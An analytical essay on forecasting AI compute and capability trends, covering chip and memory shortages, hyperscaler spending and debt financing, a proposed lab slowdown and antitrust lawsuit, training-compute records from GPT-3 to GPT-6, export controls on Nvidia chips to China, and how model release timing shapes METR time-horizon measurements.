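Because all the designers depend on the same suppliers, they have run into the same shortages at the same time. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) describes two. In late 2024 and early 2025, the industry was short of packaging, which TSMC provides. After TSMC expanded its capacity, memory became the limit. The three memory makers had sold nearly everything they could produce, and Epoch AI expects the shortage to last through 2027. Some customers have reportedly offered to pay for SK hynix's new production lines and ASML machines. Advanced processors may run short next, because Nvidia's new Rubin chips use a more advanced process, and AI companies will compete with phone makers for it.

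A shortage like this limits growth at every lab, whatever the labs have planned. It also makes growth more regular in one respect. If memory is the bottleneck and demand exceeds supply, total chip output depends on the memory makers' expansion plans, and changes in any one lab's demand hardly matter. SK hynix has signed long-term agreements with 14 major customers (Hsiao, 2026, *SK Hynix's record quarter shows AI demand turning memory into a contracted*). Such contracts should make memory output easier to forecast for as long as the customers can pay.

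Spending shows a similar mix of firm-specific and shared movements. The five hyperscalers' combined capital spending has grown by a fairly steady 70 percent a year, but individual companies have been less steady. Oracle, for example, spent about $7 billion in 2023, $11 billion in 2024 and $35 billion in the four quarters to November 2025. Some averaging therefore happens even among five companies. Their decisions could still be highly correlated, because the total can stay steady until a shock affects all five. They have all been expanding on the expectation that demand for AI will keep growing, and a few good years can't show how they would react if demand disappointed.

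Until recently the five companies could pay for their capital spending out of their own earnings. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* includes a projection from June 2026 that this spending would overtake the cash from their operations in the third quarter. After that, they have to draw on savings or raise money from outside, and lenders' confidence starts to affect all of them at once.

The labs already depend on lenders. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traces nearly $50 billion of debt behind Anthropic's expansion, a plan the company announced when its annualised revenue was below $9 billion. About $34.5 billion of that is for TPUs. The arrangement works as follows:

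1. Investors lend the money to a company that exists only for this deal.
2. That company buys the TPUs in about 16 stages and leases them to Anthropic for five years.
3. Anthropic's payments cover the interest and repay the loans.
4. If Anthropic stops paying, Broadcom covers losses on $30 billion of the debt, up to a reported limit of $29 billion.

Lenders accepted 5.75 percent interest on the largest of the parts that Broadcom covers. They wanted 8.5 percent on the $4.5 billion that Broadcom doesn't cover, partly because they would also be repaid last. Another $15.2 billion pays for five data centres. Google has promised to cover some of the losses if Fluidstack, which rents the data centres on Anthropic's behalf, stops paying.

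Epoch AI concludes that money is unlikely to be the immediate limit on compute. This is convincing for a single lab in normal times, because investors lent a great deal to a company with little revenue, some of them without a guarantee. It is less convincing for a general downturn, because Anthropic's guarantors, Broadcom and Google, earn money from the same boom as Anthropic. If demand for AI fell, Anthropic would be most likely to miss its payments just when its guarantors were losing business too.

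The deal also ties competitors together. Broadcom and the investment firms Apollo and Blackstone describe it as the first of a series that could finance more than 20 gigawatts of equipment by 2028, for OpenAI as well as Anthropic. Google competes with Anthropic but also rents chips to it and guarantees part of its data-centre debt, and it rents capacity from SpaceX, another competitor. Because of these ties, the five companies' decisions can't be treated as statistically independent.

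Investors' confidence did weaken in the autumn of 2026, after Epoch AI published that analysis. On 5 November the Nasdaq Composite, which includes many technology companies, fell 5.5 percent, to about 12 percent below its October record, according to The Next Web's *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months* (2026). Reuters reported that investors were worried about financing, the returns on AI spending, and whether the Democrats' victory in the midterm elections would slow data-centre construction. Over October and November, the PHLX index of chip companies lost a quarter of its value, as 24/7 Wall St. reported in *Chip Stocks Just Fell More Than 10% for a Second Straight Month* (2026). Because an index averages over many companies, independent bad news would barely have moved it, so a fall this large must come mostly from something the companies share.

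Later that month the Bank of England warned that borrowing for AI was adding to risks in the global financial system. According to Reuters, the largest cloud companies were on course to issue more than $300 billion of bonds in 2026, and the Bank called AI financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque". Circular financing, in which suppliers help fund their own customers, is a direct reason to expect a high correlation, because a customer's financial trouble also hurts its supplier.

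Falling share prices do not necessarily mean falling chip orders, however. Companies had already raised much of the money for the data centres that will open in 2027, and Anthropic's TPU lenders expect to pay out about $24 billion by that summer. If the loss of confidence lasts, it should take a year or more to appear in the compute data. An unchanged compute trend in early 2027 would therefore be weak evidence about whether investors can change it.

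### A slowdown by agreement

Five companies can also agree among themselves, which five thousand can't. An agreement to slow down would bring the correlation between its members close to 1 on the day it took effect. It would also be a slope shock, because it would change their growth rates for as long as it lasted.

How independently the labs act became a practical question in September 2026, when leaders of several labs publicly supported slowing AI development. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver so that the companies could discuss safety. Sam Altman of OpenAI said that safety work needn't wait for a waiver. On 18 September, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that their leaders' statements amounted to an illegal agreement between competitors. The Associated Press covered the case in *Lawsuit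 says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026).

The legal position has not become much clearer since. The US Chamber of Commerce, a business association, put the question to antitrust experts for *AI & Antitrust* (2026), published in November. Most of those who answered opposed a formal exemption but would welcome guidance from regulators. Spending also shows no sign of slowing so far. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter, more than its cloud bill of roughly $7 billion for the whole of 2025. But the quarter ended less than two weeks after the lawsuit, and most such spending comes from contracts that companies had signed much earlier.

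The effect of an agreement depends on the series. Suppose the four companies in the lawsuit stopped adding compute for a year while everyone else's compute tripled. The four companies used about 32 percent of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025, so the world total would grow by a factor of 2.4 instead of 3, leaving it less than three months behind where it would otherwise have been. In a shortage the effect would be even smaller, because other customers would buy the chips that the four companies turned down.

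The record for the largest training run would be more exposed, since those four labs are the most likely to set it. But an agreement that left out Meta might not hold the record down for long. Meta's frontier lab had 57 percent as much compute as OpenAI at the end of 2025. If OpenAI stood still while Meta kept quadrupling its compute each year and put the same share of it into its largest run as OpenAI, Meta would catch up in about five months. The four labs would then have a strong reason to leave the agreement. The agreement therefore works only if Meta joins or stays well behind, and a developer outside the United States could eventually cause the same problem.

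Antitrust law makes an agreement between the labs less likely, because companies that fear being sued will avoid even discussing one. A waiver from the US government would remove that obstacle, so a government decision could make the labs' choices more correlated without any change in their supply of chips. Nobody can forecast such a decision from past growth in compute.

### Which effect is strongest at each layer

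Among the labs, substitution has been the strongest effect while chips have been scarce. The 14 percent noise calculated earlier for five independent labs is therefore probably too high for their combined compute at present. It would be too low in a financing crisis, because no lab would have the money to take over what another gave up. Substitution does less to steady the record for the largest training run, since a lab that rents a competitor's data centre doesn't automatically start a larger run. Agreement is a real possibility only among labs and among governments, and the lawsuit shows how hard it would be for the labs.

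Common shocks matter most for the cloud owners. They compete for tenants and could eventually replace each other's buildings, but they buy from the same suppliers, expect the same growth in demand, and increasingly borrow from the same investors. Chip designers are in much the same position. Nvidia's customers can turn to TPUs if an Nvidia product fails, but only if memory and packaging are available for both.

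Memory makers can cover for one another when one of them has a production fault, as Samsung did in 2026, but not when a customer as large as Nvidia changes its schedule. Nvidia adjusted its production plans for Rubin that year, and because Rubin needs HBM4, the change affected what every memory maker could sell.

Independence is hardly relevant to TSMC and ASML, because each is a single company whose misfortunes affect everyone who depends on it. American export licensing also has a single decider, but it directly covers only chips that leave the country, and controlling factory equipment requires the agreement of allied governments.

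Forecasters of total AI compute should therefore focus less on what any one lab will do and more on memory, TSMC and the bond market. The labs' choices still matter for forecasting the largest training run, at least until two or three labs use most of the world's chips and suppliers determine how fast the largest run grows too.

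## What single decisions have done to compute and chip series

Over the past decade, single companies have repeatedly moved the record for the largest training run or changed forecasters' estimates of how fast that record grows. Totals across companies have mostly stayed on trend. Even when a government ruling ended most of one chip's sales to China, the effect on worldwide chip sales was hard to see.

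### How fast training compute grew

Epoch AI's 2024 study used a top-ten definition of frontier models, under which a model stays in the data after larger ones overtake it. For individual companies, the study used models that were among the company's ten largest at release. It also covered a broader group of notable models, which are highly cited, widely used, historically important or the best on some benchmark.

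| Models | Period | Growth per year | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notable models | 2010 to May 2024 | 4.1× | 3.7–4.6× |
| Notable models | February 2022 to May 2024 | 4.4× | 1.5–11.8× |
| Running top ten | 2010 to May 2024 | 5.3× | 4.9–5.7× |
| OpenAI | August 2017 to May 2024 | 5× | 3–10× |
| Google DeepMind | July 2012 to May 2024 | 5× | 4–6× |
| Meta | July 2015 to May 2024 | 7× | 5–10× |

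The central estimates agree quite well, which is why Epoch AI recommends a growth rate of 4 to 5 times a year. But the intervals for single companies are wide enough to make long forecasts nearly useless. OpenAI's interval includes both 3 and 10 times a year, which over five years would multiply compute by 243 and 100,000 respectively. Some of this uncertainty comes from having few models per company rather than from erratic behaviour.

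Short periods are no better for detecting changes in the growth rate. The data for the 27 months to May 2024 are compatible with growth as slow as 1.5 times a year or as fast as nearly 12 times, so the rate could have changed a good deal without anyone being able to tell.

The three companies' top models grew at broadly similar rates, so the field's smooth trend doesn't depend on a fast company making up for a slow one. The similar rates fit the view that rivals keep pace with each other, but three companies with such wide intervals are too little evidence to establish it.

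### Two Go programs

DeepMind's AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, both from 2017, used far more compute than anything else at the time. Most of that compute went into simulating the games of Go that the programs learned from.

Epoch AI found that growth in compute at the frontier slowed around 2018, and described the data with two straight lines that meet at the break. Two very high points just before the break, both Go programs from one company, raise the place where the lines meet, which makes the first line steeper and the second flatter. Growth after the break is 3.3 times a year (2.8 to 4.1) with the Go programs included and 4.2 times (3.6 to 4.9) without them. Over five years the first rate gives 390-fold growth and the second 1,300-fold, so the two programs change the forecast by a factor of about three.

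The effect is smaller if the fit allows compute to jump at the break as well as change slope. The rate is then 4.4 with the Go programs and 4.8 without them. Forecasters have to choose between these two kinds of fit even if they don't know about AlphaGo, and Epoch AI says the results are sensitive to that choice.

It left the two programs out of its preferred estimate because they were unusual systems, which seems right for a forecast of language models. But the concern about concentrated decision-making is that a single company can pursue an unusual project, and removing such projects makes the data look smoother than they are. A forecast of when some developer will first pass a compute threshold should include the two programs, because another unusual project could pass it early.

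The Go programs also affected the best-known early estimate of growth in training compute. *AI and Compute*, published by OpenAI in May 2018, found that the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, or grown 11.5-fold a year. The highest point on its chart was AlphaGo Zero, at roughly 2 × 10^23 FLOP. Extending the trend from there gives about 10^26 FLOP by May 2020, some 300 times the 3 × 10^23 FLOP used to train GPT-3, which OpenAI released that month.

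Leaving out AlphaGo wouldn't have made that forecast accurate, because growth slowed around 2018 with or without it in the data. Epoch AI tentatively suggests that early experiments were small compared with the hardware available, so researchers could scale up quickly once they saw that scaling worked. Beyond about 10^22 FLOP, they needed large dedicated clusters, which took longer to build. If so, the largest known change in the growth rate came from a limit that every developer reached and that additional developers would have reached too.

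### From GPT-3 to Grok 4

Epoch AI also checked whether its growth rates could reproduce later records when starting from GPT-3 alone. The table extends this check to two xAI models, using Epoch AI's later estimates. Grok-3, which Epoch AI estimates at 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP, was the first model in Epoch AI's data to pass 10^26 FLOP. Figures in the table are in units of 10^25 FLOP.

| Model | Released | Estimated compute | Growth of 4× a year from GPT-3 | Growth of 5× a year from GPT-3 |
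|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Gemini Ultra | December 2023 | 5 | 4 | 8 |
| Grok-3 | February 2025 | 46 | 21 | 60 |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 50 | 36 | 112 |

All four models lie between the two lines. At growth of 4 times a year, being off by a factor of two means being off by six months, so even the worst of these forecasts would have got the date nearly right. OpenAI, Google and xAI each set at least one of the records, and xAI didn't exist when GPT-3 came out.

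This is a good result for extrapolation, but the test is easier than it looks because Epoch AI estimated the rate of 4 to 5 times a year from data that included GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra. A forecaster in 2020 would have had to choose between 3.2 times a year, the rate for notable models up to then, and 6.9 times a year, the rate for frontier models. The lower rate gives 0.8 × 10^25 FLOP for GPT-4 and the higher one gives 7 × 10^25. GPT-4's actual figure was roughly three times the lower forecast and a third of the higher one. For Gemini Ultra, released nine months later, the two forecasts differ by a factor of 15.

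### Why GPT-5 was smaller than GPT-4.5

OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025 and GPT-5 in August. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), GPT-5's final training run very likely used less compute than GPT-4.5's, although every earlier GPT had used more than its predecessor. Each whole-number generation had used about 100 times the compute of the last, and at that rate GPT-5 would have used about 2 × 10^27 FLOP.

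Labs used to spend about 100 times as much compute on pre-training as on post-training, which follows it. Around September 2024, developers found ways to scale up post-training by teaching models to reason through a problem before answering. Tripling the small post-training budget then helped at least as much as tripling the large pre-training budget. Epoch AI estimates that the new methods let a lab cut pre-training about tenfold without losing performance. In its illustration, a model with $20 million of pre-training and $2 million of the new post-training matches an older model with $200 million of pre-training and $2 million of the old post-training.

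OpenAI could in principle have used the new methods on a model as large as GPT-4.5, but Epoch AI thinks OpenAI lacked the time. Experiments on a larger model are slower and need more compute, and good post-training data takes a while to collect. Meanwhile, Anthropic's models were better at coding, and some people had been expecting a model called GPT-5 since late 2023.

Chips were scarce too. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* quotes an estimate by Josh You of Epoch AI that OpenAI had about 500,000 GPUs at the start of 2025. A run of 10^27 FLOP would have needed at least 200,000 of them, and would probably have occupied around half of the company's chips for three months. OpenAI also needed those chips for experiments and for its customers. Josh You pointed out that the old rule of a hundredfold larger model every two years couldn't last in any case, because it requires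 capacity to grow tenfold each year, which he called unrealistic.

Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's spending on R&D compute, which includes experiments as well as final training runs, rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025. The 2024 figure is approximate because it includes research hardware whose cost OpenAI spreads over several years, and Epoch AI had to guess how many.

GPT-4.5's final run probably cost a little less than $500 million, so it took at most a tenth of one year's R&D budget. A company can cut or multiply such a small part of its budget without changing the rest much, which explains how the largest run could shrink while the total nearly doubled. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker's forecast assumes that training runs and experiments keep constant shares of R&D compute, but those shares changed at OpenAI in 2025.

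The slowdown in training compute after GPT-4 was less clearly the decision of a single company. In the two and a half years after GPT-4, most of the best models, including Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and OpenAI's o3, used less than three times its compute, whereas growth of 4 times a year would have meant 32 times. Several labs chose post-training that used less compute over larger runs because the same discovery and the same chip shortage affected them all. A hundred labs would probably have done the same.

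xAI did the opposite and built very large models, an approach that Andrew Lohn of CSET described to Transformer as an attempt at brute force. Those models kept the record on its trend in 2025. Without them, the largest known model in February would probably have been GPT-4.5, and outsiders can't say whether that was on the trend. One list from Epoch AI gives it 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP, marked as a low-precision estimate, while its probable cluster and training time imply between 1 and 6 × 10^26. The trend called for at least 2 × 10^26.

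The record looked smooth in 2025 largely because one company disagreed with the others about how to spend its money. The extrapolation was correct, but a forecaster could easily have been wrong for reasons that no past data would have revealed.

### What happened with GPT-6

In September 2025 Epoch AI predicted that OpenAI's next flagship would probably use more training compute than GPT-4.5. By one estimate, labs could expand the new kind of post-training tenfold every four months. At that rate, post-training that started at a hundredth of the pre-training budget would match it in eight months. After that, scaling up post-training alone would cost about as much as scaling up both, and larger pre-training runs would become attractive again.

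The prediction came true on 3 September 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. 吕 (2026) describes it in *超十万张GPU训练之后，OpenAI新模型仍面临安全挑战* as OpenAI's largest training project so far. Aidan Clark, an OpenAI vice-president of research, said it was the first to use more than 100,000 GPUs for pre-training. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said the GPUs were from the Blackwell generation, according to PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used* (2026). OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) adds that the model isn't a modification of an earlier one, so it isn't just an old model with more post-training.

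OpenAI has not published GPT-6's training compute, but it can be roughly estimated from the hardware. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4.5 trained on 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days. A Blackwell chip does about 2.5 times as many operations per second as an H100, so GPT-6's cluster was 2.5 to 6 times as powerful as GPT-4.5's. If GPT-6 trained for about as long, and its chips ran at 40 percent of their theoretical speed, pre-training took between 0.8 × 10^27 and 1.4 × 10^27 FLOP.

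Growth of 4 times a year from GPT-3 gives 1.8 × 10^27 FLOP for that date, and growth of 5 times a year gives 7 × 10^27. On these assumptions, GPT-6 was two to seven months behind the slower trend and well short of the faster one. Counting post-training compute would bring it closer. OpenAI may have been slightly faster than You expected, since he had told Transformer that he didn't expect another pre-training run of 10^27 FLOP until 2027.

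The series returned to near its old trend after 18 months, which is some evidence that competition pulls a series back after a level shock. It's only one case, though, and the return had specific causes. The cheaper alternative was running out, and OpenAI's new data centre in Abilene, Texas, had come into use.

OpenAI also made a more abrupt decision in 2026. In August, Yicai, the Chinese business news site that carried 吕's article, reported that the company had suspended the training of frontier models for two weeks because its safety systems couldn't keep up. If a pause like that delays a compute record by two weeks, and the record grows fourfold a year, then on any later date the record is about 5 percent lower than it would have been without the pause. That difference is far too small to detect in estimates that may be wrong by a factor of two.

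A larger change could come from the length of training runs. Epoch AI attributes the growth of frontier training compute since 2018 to more chips (about 1.7-fold a year), longer runs (1.5-fold) and faster chips (1.4-fold). Runs can't keep getting longer, because a developer who starts later with better chips and algorithms will eventually overtake one who started early. Epoch AI puts the longest worthwhile run at about nine months and expects frontier models to reach that limit around May 2027, with a 90 percent interval from August 2025 to September 2029.

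If training runs stopped getting longer, growth in training compute would fall from about 4 times a year to just under 3, unless labs compensated by adding chips faster. This would be a slope shock to the record, and every lab would face it regardless of what its rivals did.

### Capacity grew steadily meanwhile

OpenAI's total data-centre capacity has roughly tripled each year, with no break like the one at GPT-5. Its data centres could draw 0.2 gigawatts in 2023, 0.6 in 2024 and 1.9 in 2025, the figure Epoch AI used to estimate the company's compute. A forecaster who expected capacity to triple again at the start of 2025 would have predicted 1.8 gigawatts, an error of about 5 percent. If the same forecaster had extended the growth of OpenAI's flagship models, even the direction of the forecast would have been wrong. Another tripling would bring capacity to 5.7 gigawatts at the end of 2026,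 within the five to six that outside analysts expect.

The computing capacity of the largest single data centre has also grown regularly, even though a single company can set the record. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that it has doubled every seven months since August 2024. This growth may be regular partly because a large site takes a year or more to build and its owner can't easily change its size at the last moment, whereas a lab can quickly change the size of a training run.

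Companies with these buildings could have broken the training compute record, so the pause in it was a choice. Lee (2025), in *Today’s largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, gives one site's monthly capacity, which comes to more than 4 × 10^26 FLOP. In three months, the site could have trained a model with more than twice the training compute of Grok 4, if its owner had given up every other use of the building. Lee expects a Microsoft site in Wisconsin to manage over 225 GPT-4-scale runs a month by the end of 2027, which suggests that a single company could then raise the record suddenly if it wanted to.

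### Hyperscaler spending in 2026

Forecasters have tested the combined capital spending of the five hyperscalers more carefully than any other total. Companies define this spending differently when they announce results, so Epoch AI's *Hyperscaler capex has quadrupled since GPT-4’s release* counts cash spending and new finance leases from the companies' regulatory filings. If spending keeps growing at 70 percent a year, as it has since GPT-4's release, it will reach $770 billion in 2026.

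In February, Epoch AI extended the trend to the first quarter and got $155.1 billion. *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that the actual figure was $156.1 billion, so the error was less than 1 percent. The forecast was only one quarter ahead, but assuming no growth from the previous quarter's $140.6 billion would have missed by 10 percent.

For later quarters, published totals cover only four of the companies and exclude Oracle. The second-quarter total comes from Platformonomics' *Follow the CAPEX* (2026), and the third-quarter total comes from Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*. The trend figures for those quarters extend Epoch AI's projection for the first quarter at 70 percent growth a year.

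| Quarter of 2026 | Trend for five companies | Actual spending by four companies | The four companies' growth over a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | $155bn | About $133bn | – |
| Second | $177bn | $172bn | 77% |
| Third | $202bn | $210bn | 84% |

In the third quarter, four companies spent more than the trend implied for five. They define spending somewhat differently from Epoch AI, but both growth rates are above 70 percent. If Oracle, the fifth company, spent only as much as in an average quarter of 2025, the total was about 8 percent above the trend, or roughly two months ahead of it.

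Amazon's spending rose from $54.8 billion to $78.7 billion in one quarter, accounting for more than 60 percent of the four companies' combined increase. The other three together grew by about 12 percent, slightly below the trend of 14 percent a quarter. So Amazon alone moved the total from just below its trend to clearly above it, as we would expect from Gabaix's argument about large firms. This shift was still small compared with the growth of the total.

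Spending can rise above the trend without buying more compute. In July, Amazon raised its plan for the year from about $200 billion to $220 billion and attributed the increase to the price of memory. Microsoft lowered its figure from $190 billion to $175 billion, but only because new accounting rules for its buildings moved some leases out of capital spending. In October it cut a further $5 billion because other companies were late in delivering capacity, the only one of these three changes that means less hardware was ready.

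The companies' own plans were a worse guide to 2026 spending than the trend. Epoch AI noted early in the year that company statements and analysts' projections implied slower growth. In February the four companies expected to spend around $650 billion, according to Axios' *The AI investment surge is getting even bigger* (2026). By October they expected to spend $720 billion to $740 billion, which is about the five-company trend minus a plausible amount for Oracle. OpenAI's plans for one year ahead were also lower than what it actually spent.

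Analysts expect the trend to break after 2027. Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)* shows spending of $777 billion in 2026, about $1.1 trillion in 2027, and then almost no growth, with $1.2 trillion in 2030. Growth of 70 percent a year would give $6.4 trillion in 2030, more than five times as much. Analysts' forecasts for 2026 were too low, but that is weak evidence that their 2030 forecast is too low as well, because the companies now have less cash to spare. The four companies' free cash flow, the cash left after capital spending, was $62 billion in the year to September 2026, down from $209 billion a year earlier. In the third quarter it was negative at Amazon, Google and Meta.

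### The rulings on Nvidia's sales to China

A government can stop a whole category of sales at once. Nvidia designed the H20, a weaker AI chip, to comply with American limits on exports to China. In April 2025 the US government told the company it would need a licence to sell even this chip there.

Nvidia had sold $4.6 billion of H20s in the quarter that ended that month. It took a $4.5 billion charge, mostly for chips it could no longer sell, and expected to lose about $8 billion of sales in the next quarter. It sold no H20s to customers in China that quarter. A forecast that extended the earlier growth in H20 sales to China would have been wrong within three months.

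Nvidia's total revenue still rose, from $44.1 billion to $46.7 billion, and reached $57.0 billion the next quarter. The effect on world computing power was even smaller, because an H20 has only about 15 percent of the computing power of an H100. If the chips cost about $12,000 each, $8 billion would have bought some 670,000 of them, or 100,000 H100-equivalents. Chipmakers sold roughly 13 million H100-equivalents in 2025, so the loss was about 3 percent of an average quarter's sales, or less than two weeks' growth at the 2.5-fold yearly pace given in Epoch AI's *Data Insights*.

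The same ruling mattered much more for China. Three quarters without H20s, at 100,000 H100-equivalents per quarter, would mean a loss equal to about 15 percent of the country's compute at the end of 2025. This probably understates the loss, since the H20 has fast memory and is better at running models than its computing power suggests.

In July 2025 the US government reversed its position and said it would grant licences, and in August it agreed to do so in return for 15 percent of the revenue. By then the Chinese government was discouraging companies from buying the H20. Its internet regulator had summoned Nvidia over alleged security risks, and H20 sales in the quarter to October came to only about $50 million. Air Street Press' *State of AI* (2025) reports that early in November Beijing quietly issued guidance that shut foreign chips out of state-funded data centres.

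In December 2025 President Trump said he would allow sales of the H200 to approved Chinese customers in exchange for 25 percent of the revenue. One H200 has as much computing power as six or seven H20s, so this was a much larger concession than allowing H20 sales. The US government issued formal rules in January 2026, but Chinese customs officials reportedly refused at first to let the chips in.

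Predicting Nvidia's sales in China thus required predicting the decisions of both governments. Knowing who the deciders are is of limited help when one of them reacts to the other. Someone who had foreseen the American reversal in July would have expected sales to recover, but the Chinese response prevented that.

Smuggling reduced the effect of the American export controls but didn't eliminate it. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Epoch AI considers the gap consistent with about $3 billion of smuggled chips. Even so, Transformer's *The many contradictions of Jensen Huang* estimates that the United States has about ten times as much compute as China, and attributes this to Nvidia's chips and the export controls. Epoch AI found in November 2026 that a Huawei data centre in Inner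 Mongolia had 7 percent of the capacity of the world's largest.

If compute grows fourfold a year, a tenfold gap in compute amounts to a 20-month delay. Transformer puts China's lag in model capabilities at only about seven months. Export controls can therefore hold down a country's compute for years while affecting its models' capabilities much less.

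## How release and disclosure choices shape the measured trend

Outsiders can test a model only after its developer gives them access. A public chart of AI capabilities therefore depends on when a lab releases each model, whom it allows to use it, and what it discloses about its internal work. A single company makes each of these decisions, and any of them can change the measured trend even if actual progress continues at the same pace.

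The best-known capability series appears in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a web page that METR updates as it tests public models. METR tells readers not to treat the series as a complete record of the most capable models. In May 2026 the page listed Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 as recent models without an estimate. The wait for an estimate also varies. METR published one for OpenAI's o3 on the day of the model's release, but took 39 days to publish one for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

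### How steady progress can look like a staircase

Suppose the time horizon of a lab's best internal model doubles exactly every four months. The lab releases each model after a delay, which varies because of safety tests, chip shortages or a rival's plans.

| Model | Finished | Released | Time horizon | Apparent doubling time since last release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Month 0 | Month 1 | 1 hour | – |
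| B | Month 4 | Month 5 | 2 hours | 4 months |
| C | Month 8 | Month 14 | 4 hours | 9 months |
| D | Month 12 | Month 15 | 8 hours | 1 month |
| E | Month 16 | Month 17 | 16 hours | 2 months |

The best result from a public model stays at two hours for nine months, then rises eightfold in the next three. Fitting a straight line to the logarithms of the results from the first three releases gives a doubling time of 6.8 months, while the last three releases give 1.6 months. Fitting all five gives 4.6 months, which is fairly close to the true value.

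Irregular release dates don't bias the measured trend if the lab releases every model as soon as it is ready, because each point then lies on the true trend line. A constant delay shifts the line later without changing its slope, but a delay that changes over time distorts the slope. If the delay grows by *x* months every calendar month, the public series grows at (1 − *x*) times the true rate, so a delay that lengthens from two months to five over a year makes progress look a quarter slower.

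Release timing has little effect on trends measured over long periods. A six-month change in the delay before release alters the average growth rate by half if the series covers one year, but by only about 8 percent if it covers six years. Release timing is mainly a problem for people who want to know whether the trend has recently changed.

### A plateau forecast and two releases on one day

The Wharton team that forecast a levelling-off in early 2026 was asking exactly that. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, took the 15 models that METR had classed as state of the art and fitted a sigmoid to their time horizons:

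*h* = *γσ*(*δ*₁*d* + *δ*₂).

Here *h* is the horizon, *d* is the release date, and *σ* is an S-shaped function that rises from 0 to 1. The curve starts almost exponential, reaches its inflection point at half its ceiling *γ*, and then levels off. By the inflection, the percentage growth rate has fallen to half its initial value. Ge and colleagues dated the inflection to 6 June 2025, eight months before they wrote.

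They also proposed a forecasting model in which an AI model's horizon is proportional to its base ability multiplied by a reasoning factor, with each component following its own sigmoid. They proved that a product of staggered sigmoids can keep growing fast until the last component levels off, which formalizes Gwern's picture of progress as a stack of S-curves. They estimated that base ability passed its inflection point in November 2024 and that reasoning would do so in June 2026. Their forecast stayed close to METR's exponential until about July 2026 and then flattened.

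Ge and colleagues called continued exponential growth plausible and said the data couldn't rule out either view. The plateau they described assumed no further breakthrough.

Their single sigmoid typically missed the data by about 5 minutes, compared with 18 for METR's exponential. As they acknowledged, the comparison isn't fair. They fitted the sigmoid to minimise errors in minutes, whereas METR minimised errors in the logarithm of the horizon. Measuring errors in minutes gives the newest models nearly all the weight. A 10 percent miss on a two-hour horizon is 12 minutes, while a 100 percent miss on a five-minute horizon is only 5. A handful of releases from 2025 therefore largely determined the date of the inflection.

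The paper is dated 5 February 2026, the same day that OpenAI and Anthropic both released new models. FAI's *Empiricists vs. Extrapolators* (2026), a post from an American think tank, concluded that these releases had effectively debunked the paper in real time.

Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had a time horizon of about 12 hours, according to Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026). Its predecessor, released two and a half months earlier, had a horizon of about five hours, which implies a doubling time of roughly two months for Anthropic's models. OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex had a horizon of about 6.5 hours, no better than the company's December model. If Anthropic had waited until the summer to release Opus 4.6, the newest point on the chart would have been GPT-5.3-Codex, and the trend would have appeared to be leveling off.

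Even the 12-hour estimate is uncertain, with a 95 percent interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR had only 19 software tasks that would take people more than eight hours. If the true figure is near the lower end, Anthropic had made hardly any progress.

Even before February, METR had measured one model that was hard to reconcile with the single sigmoid: Claude Opus 4.5, added in December with a horizon of about five hours. If the curve passed close to GPT-5, which had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes in August 2025, its ceiling was at most about 4.5 hours, because a sigmoid's ceiling is twice its value at the inflection. Ge and colleagues' data ended with a model released on 19 November and did not include Claude Opus 4.5.

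Later models ruled out the single sigmoid, with one reaching nearly nine times its ceiling. By November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and horizons were doubling roughly every 3.6 months, according to figures from The Information relayed in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026).

The two-component model's forecast also looks too low. Extending GPT-5's horizon at METR's old seven-month doubling time gives nearly 7 hours by July 2026. If base ability had almost levelled off by then, reasoning could at most have doubled that, to around 13 hours. A third component for whatever happened in 2026 could make the model fit, but a model that can fit any result this way isn't much use for forecasting.

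METR's more general reason for rejecting sigmoid fits is that small differences in the data produce very different fitted ceilings when only the left side of the curve is visible. This is a good argument against dating a plateau from 15 releases, but it also means METR's data could not have ruled out a plateau, which was Ge and colleagues' main point.

People who extrapolated the exponential trend also had to revise their forecasts. In January 2026 Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted a horizon of 24 hours for the end of the year, slightly above the old trend. By early March she had raised her guess to more than 100 hours, mainly because of Opus 4.6.

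The organisation that measures the trend also makes choices. In January 2026 METR added longer tasks to its test and removed flawed ones. *METR Time Horizons*, an essay about the update, puts growth at about tenfold a year afterwards, compared with 3.3-fold in METR's original estimate.

### Models that only some people can use

In spring 2026 Anthropic gave only selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview. METR added an early version of it to its time-horizon series on 8 May and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its tasks. The trend in the best models evaluators could test was now different from the trend in the best models ordinary customers could use.

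Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes two versions of one underlying model. Anyone can use Claude Fable 5.2, which has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards, but organisations must apply for Claude Mythos 5.2. If the safeguards block part of a hacking test, Fable will score below Mythos even though the underlying model is the same. METR's tasks include cybersecurity, so its estimates could also depend on which version it tests.

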